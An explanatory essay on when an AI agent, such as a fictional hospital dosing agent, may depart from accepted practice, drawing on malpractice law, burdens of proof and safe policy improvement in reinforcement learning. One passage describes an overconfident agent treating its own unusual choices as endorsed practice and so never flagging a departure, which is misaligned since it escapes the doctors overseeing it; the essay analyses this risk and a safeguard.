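# When an AI Agent May Depart from Accepted Human Practice

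## The question, its terms and one worked case

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Companies and hospitals have begun to use agents in fields that already have accepted practices, and an agent will sometimes calculate that another way is better. Whether it may then act on that calculation is a new form of an older problem. Courts have long had to decide when a professional who departed from the usual methods was careless, and doctors have long argued over when a patient may receive an unproven treatment. More recently, researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, have built methods that let a program depart from an existing way of acting only where the data support the change.

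Suppose a hospital uses an agent to choose doses of a drug. In one group of patients, the standard dose succeeds in 70% of cases. The hospital's records also cover 40 patients from the same group to whom doctors gave a higher dose, and 32 of them (80%) did well. From these figures, the agent calculates that the higher dose would help ten more patients in every hundred. May it give the higher dose to the next patient from this group? And who has to make the case, those who want the agent to use the higher dose or those who want to hold it to the standard one?

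The hospital and its figures are fictional, and two assumptions keep the arithmetic simple. The first is that the 70% is exact, as if it came from a very large number of patients, so only the 80% is uncertain. That uncertainty is considerable. If four of the 32 patients who did well on the higher dose had done badly, its success rate would also have been 70% (28 of 40). The second assumption is that the records are unbiased, that is, that the 40 patients resembled the rest of the group in everything except the dose. Real records are often biased. For example, doctors may have given the higher dose mainly to stronger patients, who would have done well on either dose.

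Dosing systems of roughly this kind exist. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials in diabetes, covers both software that advises doctors on insulin and closed-loop systems that adjust the insulin themselves. Few of today's medical agents, though, have permission to act on an unusual idea of their own. The clearest example of a restricted agent is in Utah, where the company Doctronic runs an AI that renews prescriptions under a temporary waiver of state rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, but it may not issue new prescriptions or change a treatment plan. According to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*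 (2026), the state opened a path in October 2026 for an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case.

### Practice, departure, burden and standard

Accepted practice, or the default, means what competent people in the field do, or would endorse doing, in the situation the agent faces. If competent doctors would halve the dose for a patient with failing kidneys, then half the dose is accepted practice for that patient, even though most patients get more. A grave or surprising choice can therefore fall within accepted practice. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent in charge of care for a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer. The agent weighs a minimal gain in survival against considerable toxicity and the patient's declining condition, and recommends palliative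 care. Many oncologists would recommend the same for someone that frail, and when they would, the agent has followed the default.

A departure is an action that differs from accepted practice in a way that could matter to the outcome. Giving the higher dose is a departure, but giving most drugs ten minutes late is not. An agent that departs still pursues the goal its designers set, but not in the way people usually do. Departure therefore differs from "intelligent deviation", which Stanford Law School's *AI Liability* uses to mean an AI's ability to stray from its own objective where straying is optimal.

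The burden of justification is the duty to give adequate reasons or evidence, so that whoever bears it loses if the evidence is unclear. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. Both ideas come from the courtroom, where people often conflate them. FindLaw's *Burden of Proof* notes that "burden of proof" sometimes means the standard. Lawyers also divide the burden in two. EBSCO's *Burden of proof* explains that a party with the burden of production must bring enough evidence to support its claim at all, while a party with the burden of persuasion must convince the judge or jury. The burden of justification resembles the burden of persuasion.

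Standards of proof differ in how much certainty they require. In most civil cases, a party must prove its claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning the claim is more likely true than not. In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, which EBSCO puts at about 90 to 95% certainty. The "clear and convincing" evidence standard falls between these two. The encyclopedia entry *Burden of Persuasion* gives the example of civil commitment, the confinement of a person for psychiatric care. The US Supreme Court required the middle standard for such cases in *Addington v. Texas* (1979).

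In the dosing case, the burden of proof determines which dose the patient gets if everyone agrees that the 40 records leave the matter unclear. The patient gets the standard dose if the people who favor the higher dose bear the burden, and the higher dose if the people who object to it bear the burden. The standard of proof determines how good the records must be to settle the matter. Raising the standard of proof always helps the side that does not bear the burden, so the effect of demanding "strong evidence" depends on which side must provide it.

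In medicine, most current answers put the burden of proof on the AI. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA* that under the American Medical Association's framework, AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, is among the experts in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) who do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors. Both positions concern whether an AI may practice at all, and neither settles what an AI that has been allowed to practice may do when its calculation disagrees with accepted practice.

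### Four outcomes and two errors

The agent either departs or adheres, and either choice may turn out to be the wrong one.

| | The departure would be better | Accepted practice would be better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent departs | Correct departure | Mistaken departure |
| The agent adheres | Mistaken adherence | Correct adherence |

In the dosing case, the better dose is the one with the higher true success rate in the patient's group. One patient's result does not show which dose that is. If the higher dose succeeds 80% of the time, one patient in five will still do badly on it, through bad luck rather than a mistake in the agent's choice.

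Mistaken departures are easier to notice than mistaken adherence to standard practice. If a patient does badly on an unusual dose, people look at the dose first, but if it happens on the standard dose, the result looks like one of the expected 30%, and no one learns that the higher dose might have worked. The dispute over Doctronic includes an example of this less visible error. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter demanding that the state suspend the program. One of the board's warnings, quoted by States Newsroom, was that patients who keep refilling without assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". An agent that can only renew prescriptions cannot wrongly change a treatment, but it will renew the wrong drug as readily as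 the right one unless a check or a doctor catches the case.

With fixed evidence, any rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. Suppose that before anyone looks at the 40 records, the hospital tells the agent to switch to the higher dose only if at least a set number of those patients did well. Suppose also that the higher dose's true success rate is unknown but is either 60% (worse than the standard dose) or 80% (better). The chance of each error then follows from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes in 40 patients.

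| Successes required out of 40 | Chance of a mistaken departure if the true rate is 60% | Chance of a mistaken adherence if the true rate is 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 13% | 4% |
| 30 | 4% | 16% |
| 32 | under 1% | 41% |

Raising the requirement from 28 to 32 successes nearly eliminates mistaken departures, but it also means rejecting a better dose four times in ten. Any requirement involves this trade-off, because with only 40 patients a worse dose can by chance produce the same results as a better one. More evidence reduces both errors. With 100 records and a requirement of 70 successes, the same proportion as 28 out of 40, the chance of a mistaken departure falls to about 2% and the chance of a mistaken adherence to under 1%. But collecting the other 60 records means giving 60 more patients the higher dose while it is still uncertain whether that dose is better.

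### Negligence, randomized trials and reinforcement learning

Negligence law deals with harm caused by carelessness. LibreTexts' *Negligence* lists four elements that a person suing must establish: the defendant owed a duty to act reasonably, the defendant breached that duty by falling short of the standard of care, the breach caused harm, and the harm is a loss that the law recognizes. In its example, a driver who has neglected faulty brakes for years fails to stop at an intersection and hits an ambulance, killing the patient inside. The driver owed other road users reasonable care, breached that duty by driving on bad brakes, and caused a death. Because all four elements are necessary, nobody can sue an equally careless driver for negligence if that driver gets home without an accident. A negligence suit over the higher dose would likewise be possible only after a patient had been harmed,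 and the defendant would be a hospital, a doctor or a company, since an AI agent is not a legal person. Utah preserved the right of Doctronic's users to bring such a suit. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the waiver takes away no legal remedy from anyone the AI harms.

A randomized trial compares treatments before doctors adopt them widely. The researchers assign each patient to a treatment by chance, so that any other differences between the groups, including those nobody thought to measure, are also due to chance. They name in advance a primary outcome, the result by which they will compare the treatments. A trial usually has two groups that run side by side, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current guideline for reporting randomized trials, concentrates on this design.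 Ethicists commonly require clinical equipoise before a trial starts, meaning real disagreement or uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this form on an AI dosing system for type 2 diabetes. The researchers randomly assigned 75 hospital patients to insulin doses that the AI recommended and 74 to doses that senior physicians chose. The primary outcome was the share of time over five days that a patient's glucose stayed in the target range, which was 76.4% with the AI and 73.6% with the physicians. The researchers aimed only to show that the AI was not worse by 6 percentage points or more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, which met that test but did not show that the AI was better. Physicians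 reviewed every AI recommendation and adopted 752 of 760, so the trial tested the AI together with a doctor who could overrule it.

Ying and colleagues had to choose two error rates before they began. They allowed a 2.5% chance of passing a system that was actually worse by the full 6 points. They also recruited enough patients for an 80% chance of passing a system that was as good as the physicians, which left a 20% chance of failing it. Their accepted risk of rejecting a good system was therefore eight times their risk of passing a bad one. Such proportions are conventional in medicine and reflect a judgment about which mistake is worse.

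Reinforcement learning describes decisions in a small vocabulary, which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, define formally. A state is the situation the program is in, such as a patient's current glucose level and recent doses. An action is something the program can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state: "in this state, give the standard dose nine times in ten and the higher dose once" is a policy. After each action the program receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result, and moves to a new state. The return is the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counted for less. If the successive rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

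r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Chance affects both the rewards and the states that follow, so researchers score a policy by its expected return, the average over everything that might happen.

The vocabulary suits treatments that last for days, where today's dose changes the patient's condition before tomorrow's. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists insulin, anticoagulants, chemotherapy schedules, sepsis and anesthesia as possible uses, and says such models need testing on new patients before deployment. The fictional dosing case is simpler because it involves only one decision per patient. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, a policy's expected return is its success rate.

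A baseline policy is the existing policy, often human practice, against which researchers compare a new one. Laroche and colleagues take the baseline to be the policy that produced the data. They aim for what they call safe policy improvement, which means finding a new policy that is, with high probability, at most a stated margin worse than the baseline. In the dosing case, the baseline for comparison is to give everyone the standard dose, with an expected return of 0.70. The doctors who produced the records must sometimes have departed from that rule, because otherwise the hospital would have no records of the higher dose and the agent would have no data to calculate that it was better.

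## Finding out what the accepted practice is

An agent cannot tell whether it is departing from accepted practice until someone has established what that practice is. Competent people usually do what they would endorse doing. When they don't, "follow accepted practice" can mean either doing what they do or doing what they would endorse.

Suppose the hospital in the fictional dosing case also gives the drug to patients over 75, whose kidneys may clear it slowly. Seven doctors in ten give these patients the standard dose, mostly from habit. Two in ten give three-quarters of it and can explain why. A guideline written eight years ago recommends half. Later trials showed that no single dose suits everyone of that age. Experts who reviewed all the evidence would tell doctors to set the dose by a cheap blood test of kidney function, but hardly any doctors do so yet.

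| Meaning of "accepted practice" | How to find it out | Answer for a patient over 75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What most practitioners do | Count records or survey doctors | Standard dose |
| What a respectable minority does | Ask the minority for its reasons | Three-quarters is acceptable too |
| What a written guideline recommends | Read the guideline | Half dose |
| What experts would endorse on reflection | Convene a panel, or predict its verdict | Blood test, then a dose to match |

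A doctor who skips the blood test and gives the standard dose is following accepted practice if that means what most doctors do, but not if it means what experts would endorse. Ordinary language doesn't clearly distinguish the two. London (2006), in *Cutting Surgical Practices at the Joints*, points out that doctors who call a treatment the "standard of care" may mean that it is popular, that it ought to be used, or both.

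### The legal tests

In March 1928 a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges under tow. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them into harbor. The tugs' owner argued that most tug companies did not supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner responsible anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An industry's usual practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it does not bind the court.

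According to *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024), American courts made an exception for doctors for most of the twentieth century, letting the profession's customs set its legal standard. The main reasons courts gave were that lay jurors should not be able to condemn a method most physicians use, and that physicians could be trusted to put patients ahead of profit. The exception survives in a strong form in some states. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a decision under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". A doctor there who gave a 76-year-old the standard dose would be legally safe, while one who ran the blood test and gave a lower dose might have to justify that choice.

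English law took a different approach. John Bolam fractured both hip sockets in 1954 while receiving electroconvulsive therapy at a London psychiatric hospital. The staff had given him no muscle relaxant, and doctors disagreed about whether to use one. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital. Under *Bolam*, a field can have several accepted practices at once, and no fixed share of the profession has to support each one. The two doctors in ten who give three-quarters of the dose would therefore be as safe from a finding of negligence as the seven who give all of it.

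Under *Bolam*, a group of doctors could potentially protect a bad practice just by sharing it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, limited this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, suffered brain damage when his breathing failed in hospital and the doctor on call did not come. She said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The Lords held that a body of opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis, meaning the experts have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. They expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and did not reject it in Patrick's case. After *Bolitho*, the reasons for a practice matter as well as the number or standing of the people who follow it.

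The Washington Supreme Court went further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) and overrode the custom of a whole specialty. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) recounts that the plaintiff, who was 32, lost her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for the disease because only about one in 25,000 of them had it. The court still found her doctor negligent, reasoning that the pressure test was simple, cheap and harmless.

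The specialty had better reasons for its custom than the court recognized. Screening 25,000 young patients finds one case of glaucoma, and if the test wrongly flags even 1% of healthy people, it also produces about 250 false alarms, each of which needs follow-up. *Helling* shows the risk of overriding custom because of a single striking harm, and an agent faces that risk as much as a court does. The kidney test for patients over 75 is easier to defend because slow clearance is common at that age and the result changes the dose.

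### The 2024 Restatement

In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, approved its first Restatement of medical malpractice law. Restatements summarize the law and sometimes encourage small changes to it. Courts often cite them but do not have to follow them. Under section 5 of the malpractice Restatement, a doctor gives reasonable care by showing the skill and knowledge that comparable providers would consider competent in similar circumstances. Those circumstances include the patient's condition, the state of medical knowledge at the time and the resources available locally.

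Section 5 moves the test from what most doctors do (Medical Economics, 2025) to what their peers consider competent. A patient can now argue that a common practice is obsolete, as one of the Restatement's own illustrations shows. Peters, who advised the drafters and strongly supports the change, argues that the old rule threatened doctors who adopted defensible innovations early and protected those who kept using discredited methods.

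Peters offers fairly strong evidence that practice lags behind research. Fifteen years after a major study showed that tight glucose control reduced the complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of annual tests. Customary practice is also hard to determine. Expert witnesses rarely know what fraction of doctors would have done what the defendant did, and one physician-lawyer has suggested that only a national survey could provide that figure.

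The main dispute during drafting was over how much weight custom should keep. An early draft of the comments treated custom as "presumptively establishing" the standard of care. Opposition came from the plaintiffs' side, where critics thought that custom still counted for too much. Peters had expected it to come from defense lawyers, on the grounds that the new test broke with conventional wisdom and with other parts of the Institute's own Restatement. In January 2024 the Institute's council reached a compromise. The drafters dropped the presumption but still describe prevailing practices as "usually" competent. They also avoided the phrase "reasonable physician". Peters suspects they thought it would let jurors invent their own medical norms. He considers section 5 equivalent in practice to a "reasonable physician" standard, and UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a casebook supplement,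 calls it one. On the worry about runaway juries, Peters cites research in which doctors won half of the trials that independent medical reviewers thought the patients should have won.

A separate dispute concerns written guidelines. Under section 6, a doctor's compliance with an authoritative guideline can be enough to support a finding of reasonable care, but a patient cannot prove a breach just by showing that the doctor ignored one. Stewart and Peck (2025) argue in *A Bridge Too Far* that no court had ever treated guidelines this way. They also doubt that guidelines deserve this status. By one count they cite, more than 350 bodies have issued nearly 3,000 of them, and many conflict. In 2009, for example, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised most women to start mammograms at 50 and repeat them every two years, while the American Cancer Society was recommending yearly mammograms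 from 40. An agent told to follow "the guideline" would have needed to know which organization's guideline to use.

How much section 5 changes the law depends on each state's existing law. Peters cites a review from 2000 that found reasonable-care language in about 40% of states, and a later memorandum that found similar wording in most states' model jury instructions. Stewart and Peck count every US jurisdiction as a reasonable-care jurisdiction. But the wording is often ambiguous. New Jersey's model charge, as Healthcare Perspectives Blog quotes it, refers to the skill "normally possessed and used by the average physician", which sounds much more like custom than reasonable care.

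Courts have barely begun to use the new text. According to Healthcare Perspectives Blog, there was no known reported opinion on it by March 2025. The US Supreme Court cited the Restatement in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026, but that was a free-speech case about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. According to The ALI Adviser, the majority cited a section on patients who agree to nonstandard care, and Justice Jackson's dissent quoted section 5. The same month, the Washington Supreme Court decided *Beard v. Everett Clinic, PLLC* (2026), upholding a verdict for the doctor of a lupus patient who died with undiagnosed intestinal tuberculosis. Citing Washington's own model instructions and case law, the court noted that jurors in such cases are told that doctors' actual practice is evidence of reasonable care but "not conclusive". Neither decision adopts section 5 as the test for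 malpractice.

Courts will probably be slow to adopt the new standard. Aaron, Robertson, King and colleagues (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Mark Hall, one of the Restatement's drafters, argues more generally in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that tort law adapts to existing medical practice and is badly suited to leading reform.

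### The idealized expert-consensus standard

A Professional's peers can all be wrong about a practice. Peters describes oncologists who were so sure of radical mastectomy that they blocked trials of it for decades, while surgeons kept performing a disfiguring operation that had no added value. Those surgeons' peers would have called them competent. The bioethicist Jake Earl proposes a standard that would not depend on how confident the profession is at a given moment.

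In *Innovative Practice, Clinical Research, and the Ethical Advancement of Medicine*, Earl describes an idealized expert-consensus standard. It consists of the ways of caring for patients that a group of expert clinicians in the relevant fields would jointly endorse after an impartial, rational assessment of all the available clinical and scientific evidence. This hypothetical group is diverse and fair-minded, and has enough time to reach agreement. Earl uses the standard to define innovative practice, which he wants clinicians to justify, but it can also be used to judge real guidelines. A guideline falls short if, for example, its writers overlooked evidence or had money at stake.

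If the experts still disagree after deliberating, Earl's standard becomes a list of alternatives, such as "clinicians should use either X or Y." A doctor who picks any treatment on the list has not departed from the standard. This resembles *Bolam*, except that a treatment must survive an impartial review to get onto the list, whereas *Bolam* required only that a responsible group already accept it.

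Earl also deals with differences that do not matter. A surgeon who insists on operating in the afternoon, when all her colleagues operate in the morning, breaks a local norm but is still within the standard, because no panel of experts would object. Conversely, an intervention that most clinicians use may fall outside the standard. In the dosing case, the seven doctors in ten who give patients over 75 the standard dose without a blood test would be departing from accepted practice.

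Nobody can observe a hypothetical panel, so an AI agent has to predict what the panel would endorse. Earl accepts that hard cases call for individual judgment, which is reasonable for a doctor who can consult colleagues. But an agent that is confident in its reading of the evidence will tend to predict that impartial experts would agree. It could then class every unusual idea it has as accepted practice and never register a departure. In the original case, for example, the agent might conclude from 32 successes in 40 that any fair panel would endorse the higher dose. One safeguard is to count a practice as endorsed only if actual experts have endorsed it, and to treat the agent's forecast of their opinion as a reason to ask them.

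### Estimating practice from records

Often an agent has no panel and no good guideline, only records of what people did. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, show how a learning system can recover a baseline policy from such records by counting. Their estimate is

π̂(a | x) = N(x, a) / N(x)

where N(x) is the number of times situation x appears in the records and N(x, a) is the number of those times in which someone took action a. If the hospital's records cover 1,000 patients in one group, of whom 960 got the standard dose and 40 the higher one, the estimated baseline gives the standard dose with probability 96% and the higher dose with probability 4%. With success rates of 70% and 80%, its expected return is 0.96 × 0.70 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.704.

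The system then hands this estimate to an algorithm for safe policy improvement, such as SPIBB, which copies the baseline wherever the records are thin. Suppose that the algorithm, if it knew the true baseline, could guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ a new policy no more than ζ worse. Simão and colleagues prove that with the estimate it can still guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′, a policy no more than ζ̂ worse than the true baseline, where

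ζ̂ = ζ + (2R / (1 − γ)) × √[(3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N]

Here R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ′ is a small probability that the user chooses. N is the number of trajectories, meaning complete histories such as one patient's stay. The added term arises because the baseline is unknown. It shrinks as the number of patients grows, but not with longer records on the same patients or different algorithm settings.

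In the dosing case there is one state, two possible doses and a single decision, so R is 1 and γ can be 0. With 1,000 patients and δ′ = 0.05, the added term is 0.19. A guarantee that allows an extra loss of 19 percentage points is of little use to a hospital hoping to gain 10. The theorem has to cover the worst case, though, and the likely loss is far smaller. An estimate from 1,000 patients will usually be within one percentage point of the true rate at which doctors choose the higher dose, and an error that small changes the baseline's success rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

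Experiments by Simão and colleagues support this, at least in simulation. In one, a program had to fly a simulated helicopter toward a corner of a bounded area. Simple counting fails here because exact positions almost never repeat, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the baseline. They ran each method on 1,000 datasets at each of two sizes.

| Policy | Average score, 3,000 recorded steps | Beat the true baseline | Average score, 10,000 recorded steps | Beat the true baseline |
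| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True baseline | 2.27 | – | 2.27 | – |
| Neural-network imitation | 1.47 | 0.2% | 1.88 | 3.2% |
| SPIBB, given the true baseline | 2.85 | 92.8% | 3.34 | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, given the imitation | 2.29 | 58.2% | 2.97 | 97.3% |
| Double-DQN, a standard method that ignores the baseline | −0.77 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 7.6% |

The imitation flew worse than the original. Using the imitation as its baseline, SPIBB still beat the original 97% of the time with 10,000 steps of data, but only about 60% of the time with 3,000. Ignoring the baseline gave much worse results with either amount of data.

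One fixed program generated all of the helicopter data, and the theorem also assumes independent histories from a single baseline policy. Hospital records rarely come from a single policy, because doctors differ in how they treat patients. Suppose half of the doctors give a large dose in the morning and nothing later, while the other half give a small dose in the morning and another in the evening. An agent whose records of the patient's state omit the morning dose will learn to give a large morning dose half the time and an evening dose half the time. One patient in four then gets both the large dose and the evening dose, which no doctor would order. Adding the morning dose to the state fixes this example, but other approaches may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Both *Bolam* and Earl's standard avoid the problem by accepting each approach as a whole.

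Records can also leave out the doctors' reasons. Suppose doctors reduce the dose for the one patient in five who looks frail, but the records don't include frailty. The agent sees doctors reducing the dose for 20% of apparently identical patients, so it reduces the dose for a random 20%. Its totals match the doctors', but most of its frail patients get too high a dose. The agent also learns to copy decisions that doctors made for bad reasons. Peters notes that physicians who own an X-ray facility order far more X-rays than those who do not, and an agent trained on their records would order more as well. The physician David Eddy, whom Peters quotes, warned that defining the standard by measuring practice runs "a high risk of installing an inappropriate practice as the standard of care".

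Accepted practice can also change over time. If doctors changed the dose two years ago and the records go back ten years, about 80% of the count reflects the old dose. The hospital can discard the first eight years, but that leaves a fifth as many patients, which more than doubles the added term in the guarantee.

### Doing as people do, or as well as they do

A hospital can use the same baseline in two ways. Under a practice default, the agent should do as people do, which here means giving the standard dose. Under a performance default, it should do as well as people do, so any way of dosing is acceptable if it works for at least 70% of patients. If the higher dose really works 80% of the time, giving it departs from the practice default but meets the performance default. Safe policy improvement sets a performance default with a margin. So did the insulin trial by Ying and colleagues, which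 required the AI's results to be not much worse than the physicians' but did not require its doses to match theirs.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts a performance default into law. It requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles, framed so that authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or drowsy. A vehicle may brake earlier than a person would, or leave longer gaps, if it is safe enough. The Act keeps part of the practice default, because a self-driving vehicle must also be able to travel legally, and traffic law determines much of how people drive.

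An advantage of the practice default is that someone can check a single action against it before any harm occurs, whereas checking performance takes many cases. An 80% success rate in 40 patients is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 90%, so the hospital's records do not yet show that the higher dose meets even the 70% mark. An average can also hide who is harmed. A car that has fewer crashes overall might still hit more cyclists. The benchmark may also have to be constructed. Crash statistics cover all drivers, so someone has to decide which were careful and competent, much as someone has to decide what Earl's impartial experts would have said.

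A performance default does have one clear advantage, in that it can apply where people have no practice to copy. Closed-loop insulin systems adjust a patient's dose every few minutes, day and night. No doctor has worked that way, but researchers can still compare how long patients stay in the target blood sugar range with the system and with ordinary care.

Some situations have neither an accepted practice nor a record of results. For a disease with no treatment, Earl's default is supportive care, such as managing symptoms, and any attempt to treat the disease itself counts as innovative practice. The counting formula of Simão and colleagues is a much worse guide, because it assigns every action the same probability in a situation that never appears in the records. An agent with five possible doses would choose the largest one a fifth of the time. These equal probabilities are a mathematical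 placeholder, which designers should replace before an agent treats anyone. The obvious replacement is to hold off and call someone, as a competent person does when out of their depth. Waiting does little harm if a doctor answers within minutes. If nobody answers and the patient is getting worse, holding off is also a treatment decision, and no accepted practice supports it.

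## Deciding who must justify the departure

The hospital's 40 records favor the higher dose without settling the matter. What the agent may do next depends on whether the hospital asks for proof that the higher dose is better or for proof that it is worse. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, shows how far apart those two demands are. When n patients each succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that the observed success rate exceeds the true rate by t or more is at most

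e^(−2nt²)

Setting that limit to 5% gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n), or about 0.19 for 40 patients. At most one sample in twenty will make a dose look better than it is by 19 percentage points or more. Since the hospital observed 80%, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is above about 61%. The same bound in the other direction puts the rate below about 99%.

| Who bears the burden | What they must prove | What the records support | Dose the agent may give |
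| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those who favor the higher dose | It works in more than 70% of cases | More than about 61% | Standard |
| Those who object to it | It works in fewer than 70% of cases | Fewer than about 99% | Higher |

With 40 patients, at least 36 successes are needed to prove that the higher dose is better, and 20 or fewer to prove that it is worse. If there are 21 to 35, neither is proven, so the choice depends on which side has the burden of proof.

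More data would shrink this range. If the observed rate stayed at 80%, about 150 records would be enough to show that the higher dose is better, because t would then be 10 points. Hoeffding's bound is cautious, and with an exact binomial calculation about 70 records would be enough. Even then, 40 are too few, because if the higher dose worked 70% of the time, 11% of samples of 40 would still show 32 or more successes.

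The burden matters this much only because 95% is a demanding standard. Someone who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely should conclude from the 40 records that there is about a 91% probability that the higher dose is better. That is well above the usual civil standard, "more likely than not", so under that standard the higher dose would be chosen no matter who had the burden of proof. In a civil court, the burden affects the outcome only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing.

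### Where courts have put the burden

In *Hunter v Hanley* (1955), a Scottish doctor's hypodermic needle broke during an injection and injured the patient. Lord President Clyde, the presiding judge, held that a patient who complains of a departure must prove that there is a usual and normal practice, that the doctor did not follow it, and that no doctor of ordinary skill would have done the same if acting with ordinary care. According to MDDUS, a body that defends doctors against claims, the patient must prove these on the balance of probability, meaning "more likely than not".

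A patient harmed by the higher dose could easily prove that a usual dose exists and that the agent did not give it. Proving that no competent doctor would have given the higher dose would be much harder, because doctors had already given it to 40 patients. The patient could prove this far more easily if no doctor had ever tried that dose. The rule therefore protects an agent best when the agent does something unusual that some competent doctors already do.

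Scottish courts still apply this test. James McGraw lost his left eye in cancer surgery and claimed that a radiologist had misreported his scans. The health board objected that he had not alleged the three points from *Hunter v Hanley*. In *James McGraw against Greater Glasgow Health Board*, Lord Clark (2022) ruled that McGraw did not have to repeat the exact words. But he would need expert evidence that no ordinarily competent radiologist, taking ordinary care, would have reported the scans that way. Lord Clark added that the word "no" makes this a high standard.

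A split among experts is usually enough to defeat the claim, as it was in the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (Lords Hamblen and Burrows, 2023). Neil McCulloch died when fluid around his heart stopped it from filling. A cardiologist did not prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, since he was not in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was unclear. One expert said that doctors usually prescribe such a drug even to patients without pain, but another saw no benefit in it for them. The trial judge found neither opinion unreasonable, and the family lost. Here the *Bolam* test favors the doctor as much as the burden of proof does, because she needs the support of only one responsible body of medical opinion.

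An English judge once tried reversing the burden of proof. In *Clark v MacLennan* (1983), a surgeon operated on a patient for incontinence about a month after she gave birth, although the usual practice was to wait at least three months, and the repair failed. Mr Justice Peter Pain held that if a defendant omits a precaution and the harm it guards against then occurs, the defendant must prove both that there was no breach of duty and that any breach did not cause the harm. Under that rule, if the standard dose is meant to protect the kidneys and a patient's kidneys fail after the agent gives more, the hospital would have to justify the dose.

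The same judge applied his rule to the case of Martin Wilsher, who was born nearly three months early in 1978 and lost most of his sight to a disease of the retina. Staff had put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so their monitor gave readings that were too low and they gave him too much oxygen. His oxygen was also too high during several later periods. The judge found negligence over the catheter and, by reversing the burden of proof, over four of the later periods. For most of those four, he wrote, "The trouble is the lack of data", because staff had not measured Martin's blood often enough to show how long the high levels lasted. He still held the hospital liable because it had failed to prove that the oxygen did no harm.

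In 1986 the Court of Appeal unanimously held that the trial judge had been wrong to make the hospital disprove negligence, and it found no negligence in the four later periods. It upheld the finding about the catheter. The House of Lords in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) therefore had only causation to decide, and held that the claimant must prove that too. Excess oxygen was one of about six possible causes of Martin's blindness, and the failure to guard against it was no evidence that it had caused the blindness. The Lords ordered a new trial on causation when Martin was nine.

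In reaching that result, the House of Lords dismissed an argument that fits AI agents rather well. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), a worker at a brick kiln got dermatitis after his employer failed to provide showers. Doctors could say that showers would have lowered his risk, but not that they would have prevented the disease. Lord Wilberforce argued that whoever wrongly creates a risk should bear the loss when nobody can trace the cause. In *Wilsher*, Lord Bridge called this a minority opinion and said that *McGhee* had created no new principle. The Lords withdrew the second remark in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), an asbestos case, but did not change the result in *Wilsher*.

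Martin's missing blood readings point to a weakness in the ordinary rule. The hospital's staff chose how often to measure, and measuring rarely made it harder to prove anything against the hospital. A company that runs an AI agent likewise chooses what the agent logs. If injured patients always bear the burden of proof, poor logs protect the company. A court or regulator could therefore shift the burden to the company, but only where it failed to keep records it should have kept.

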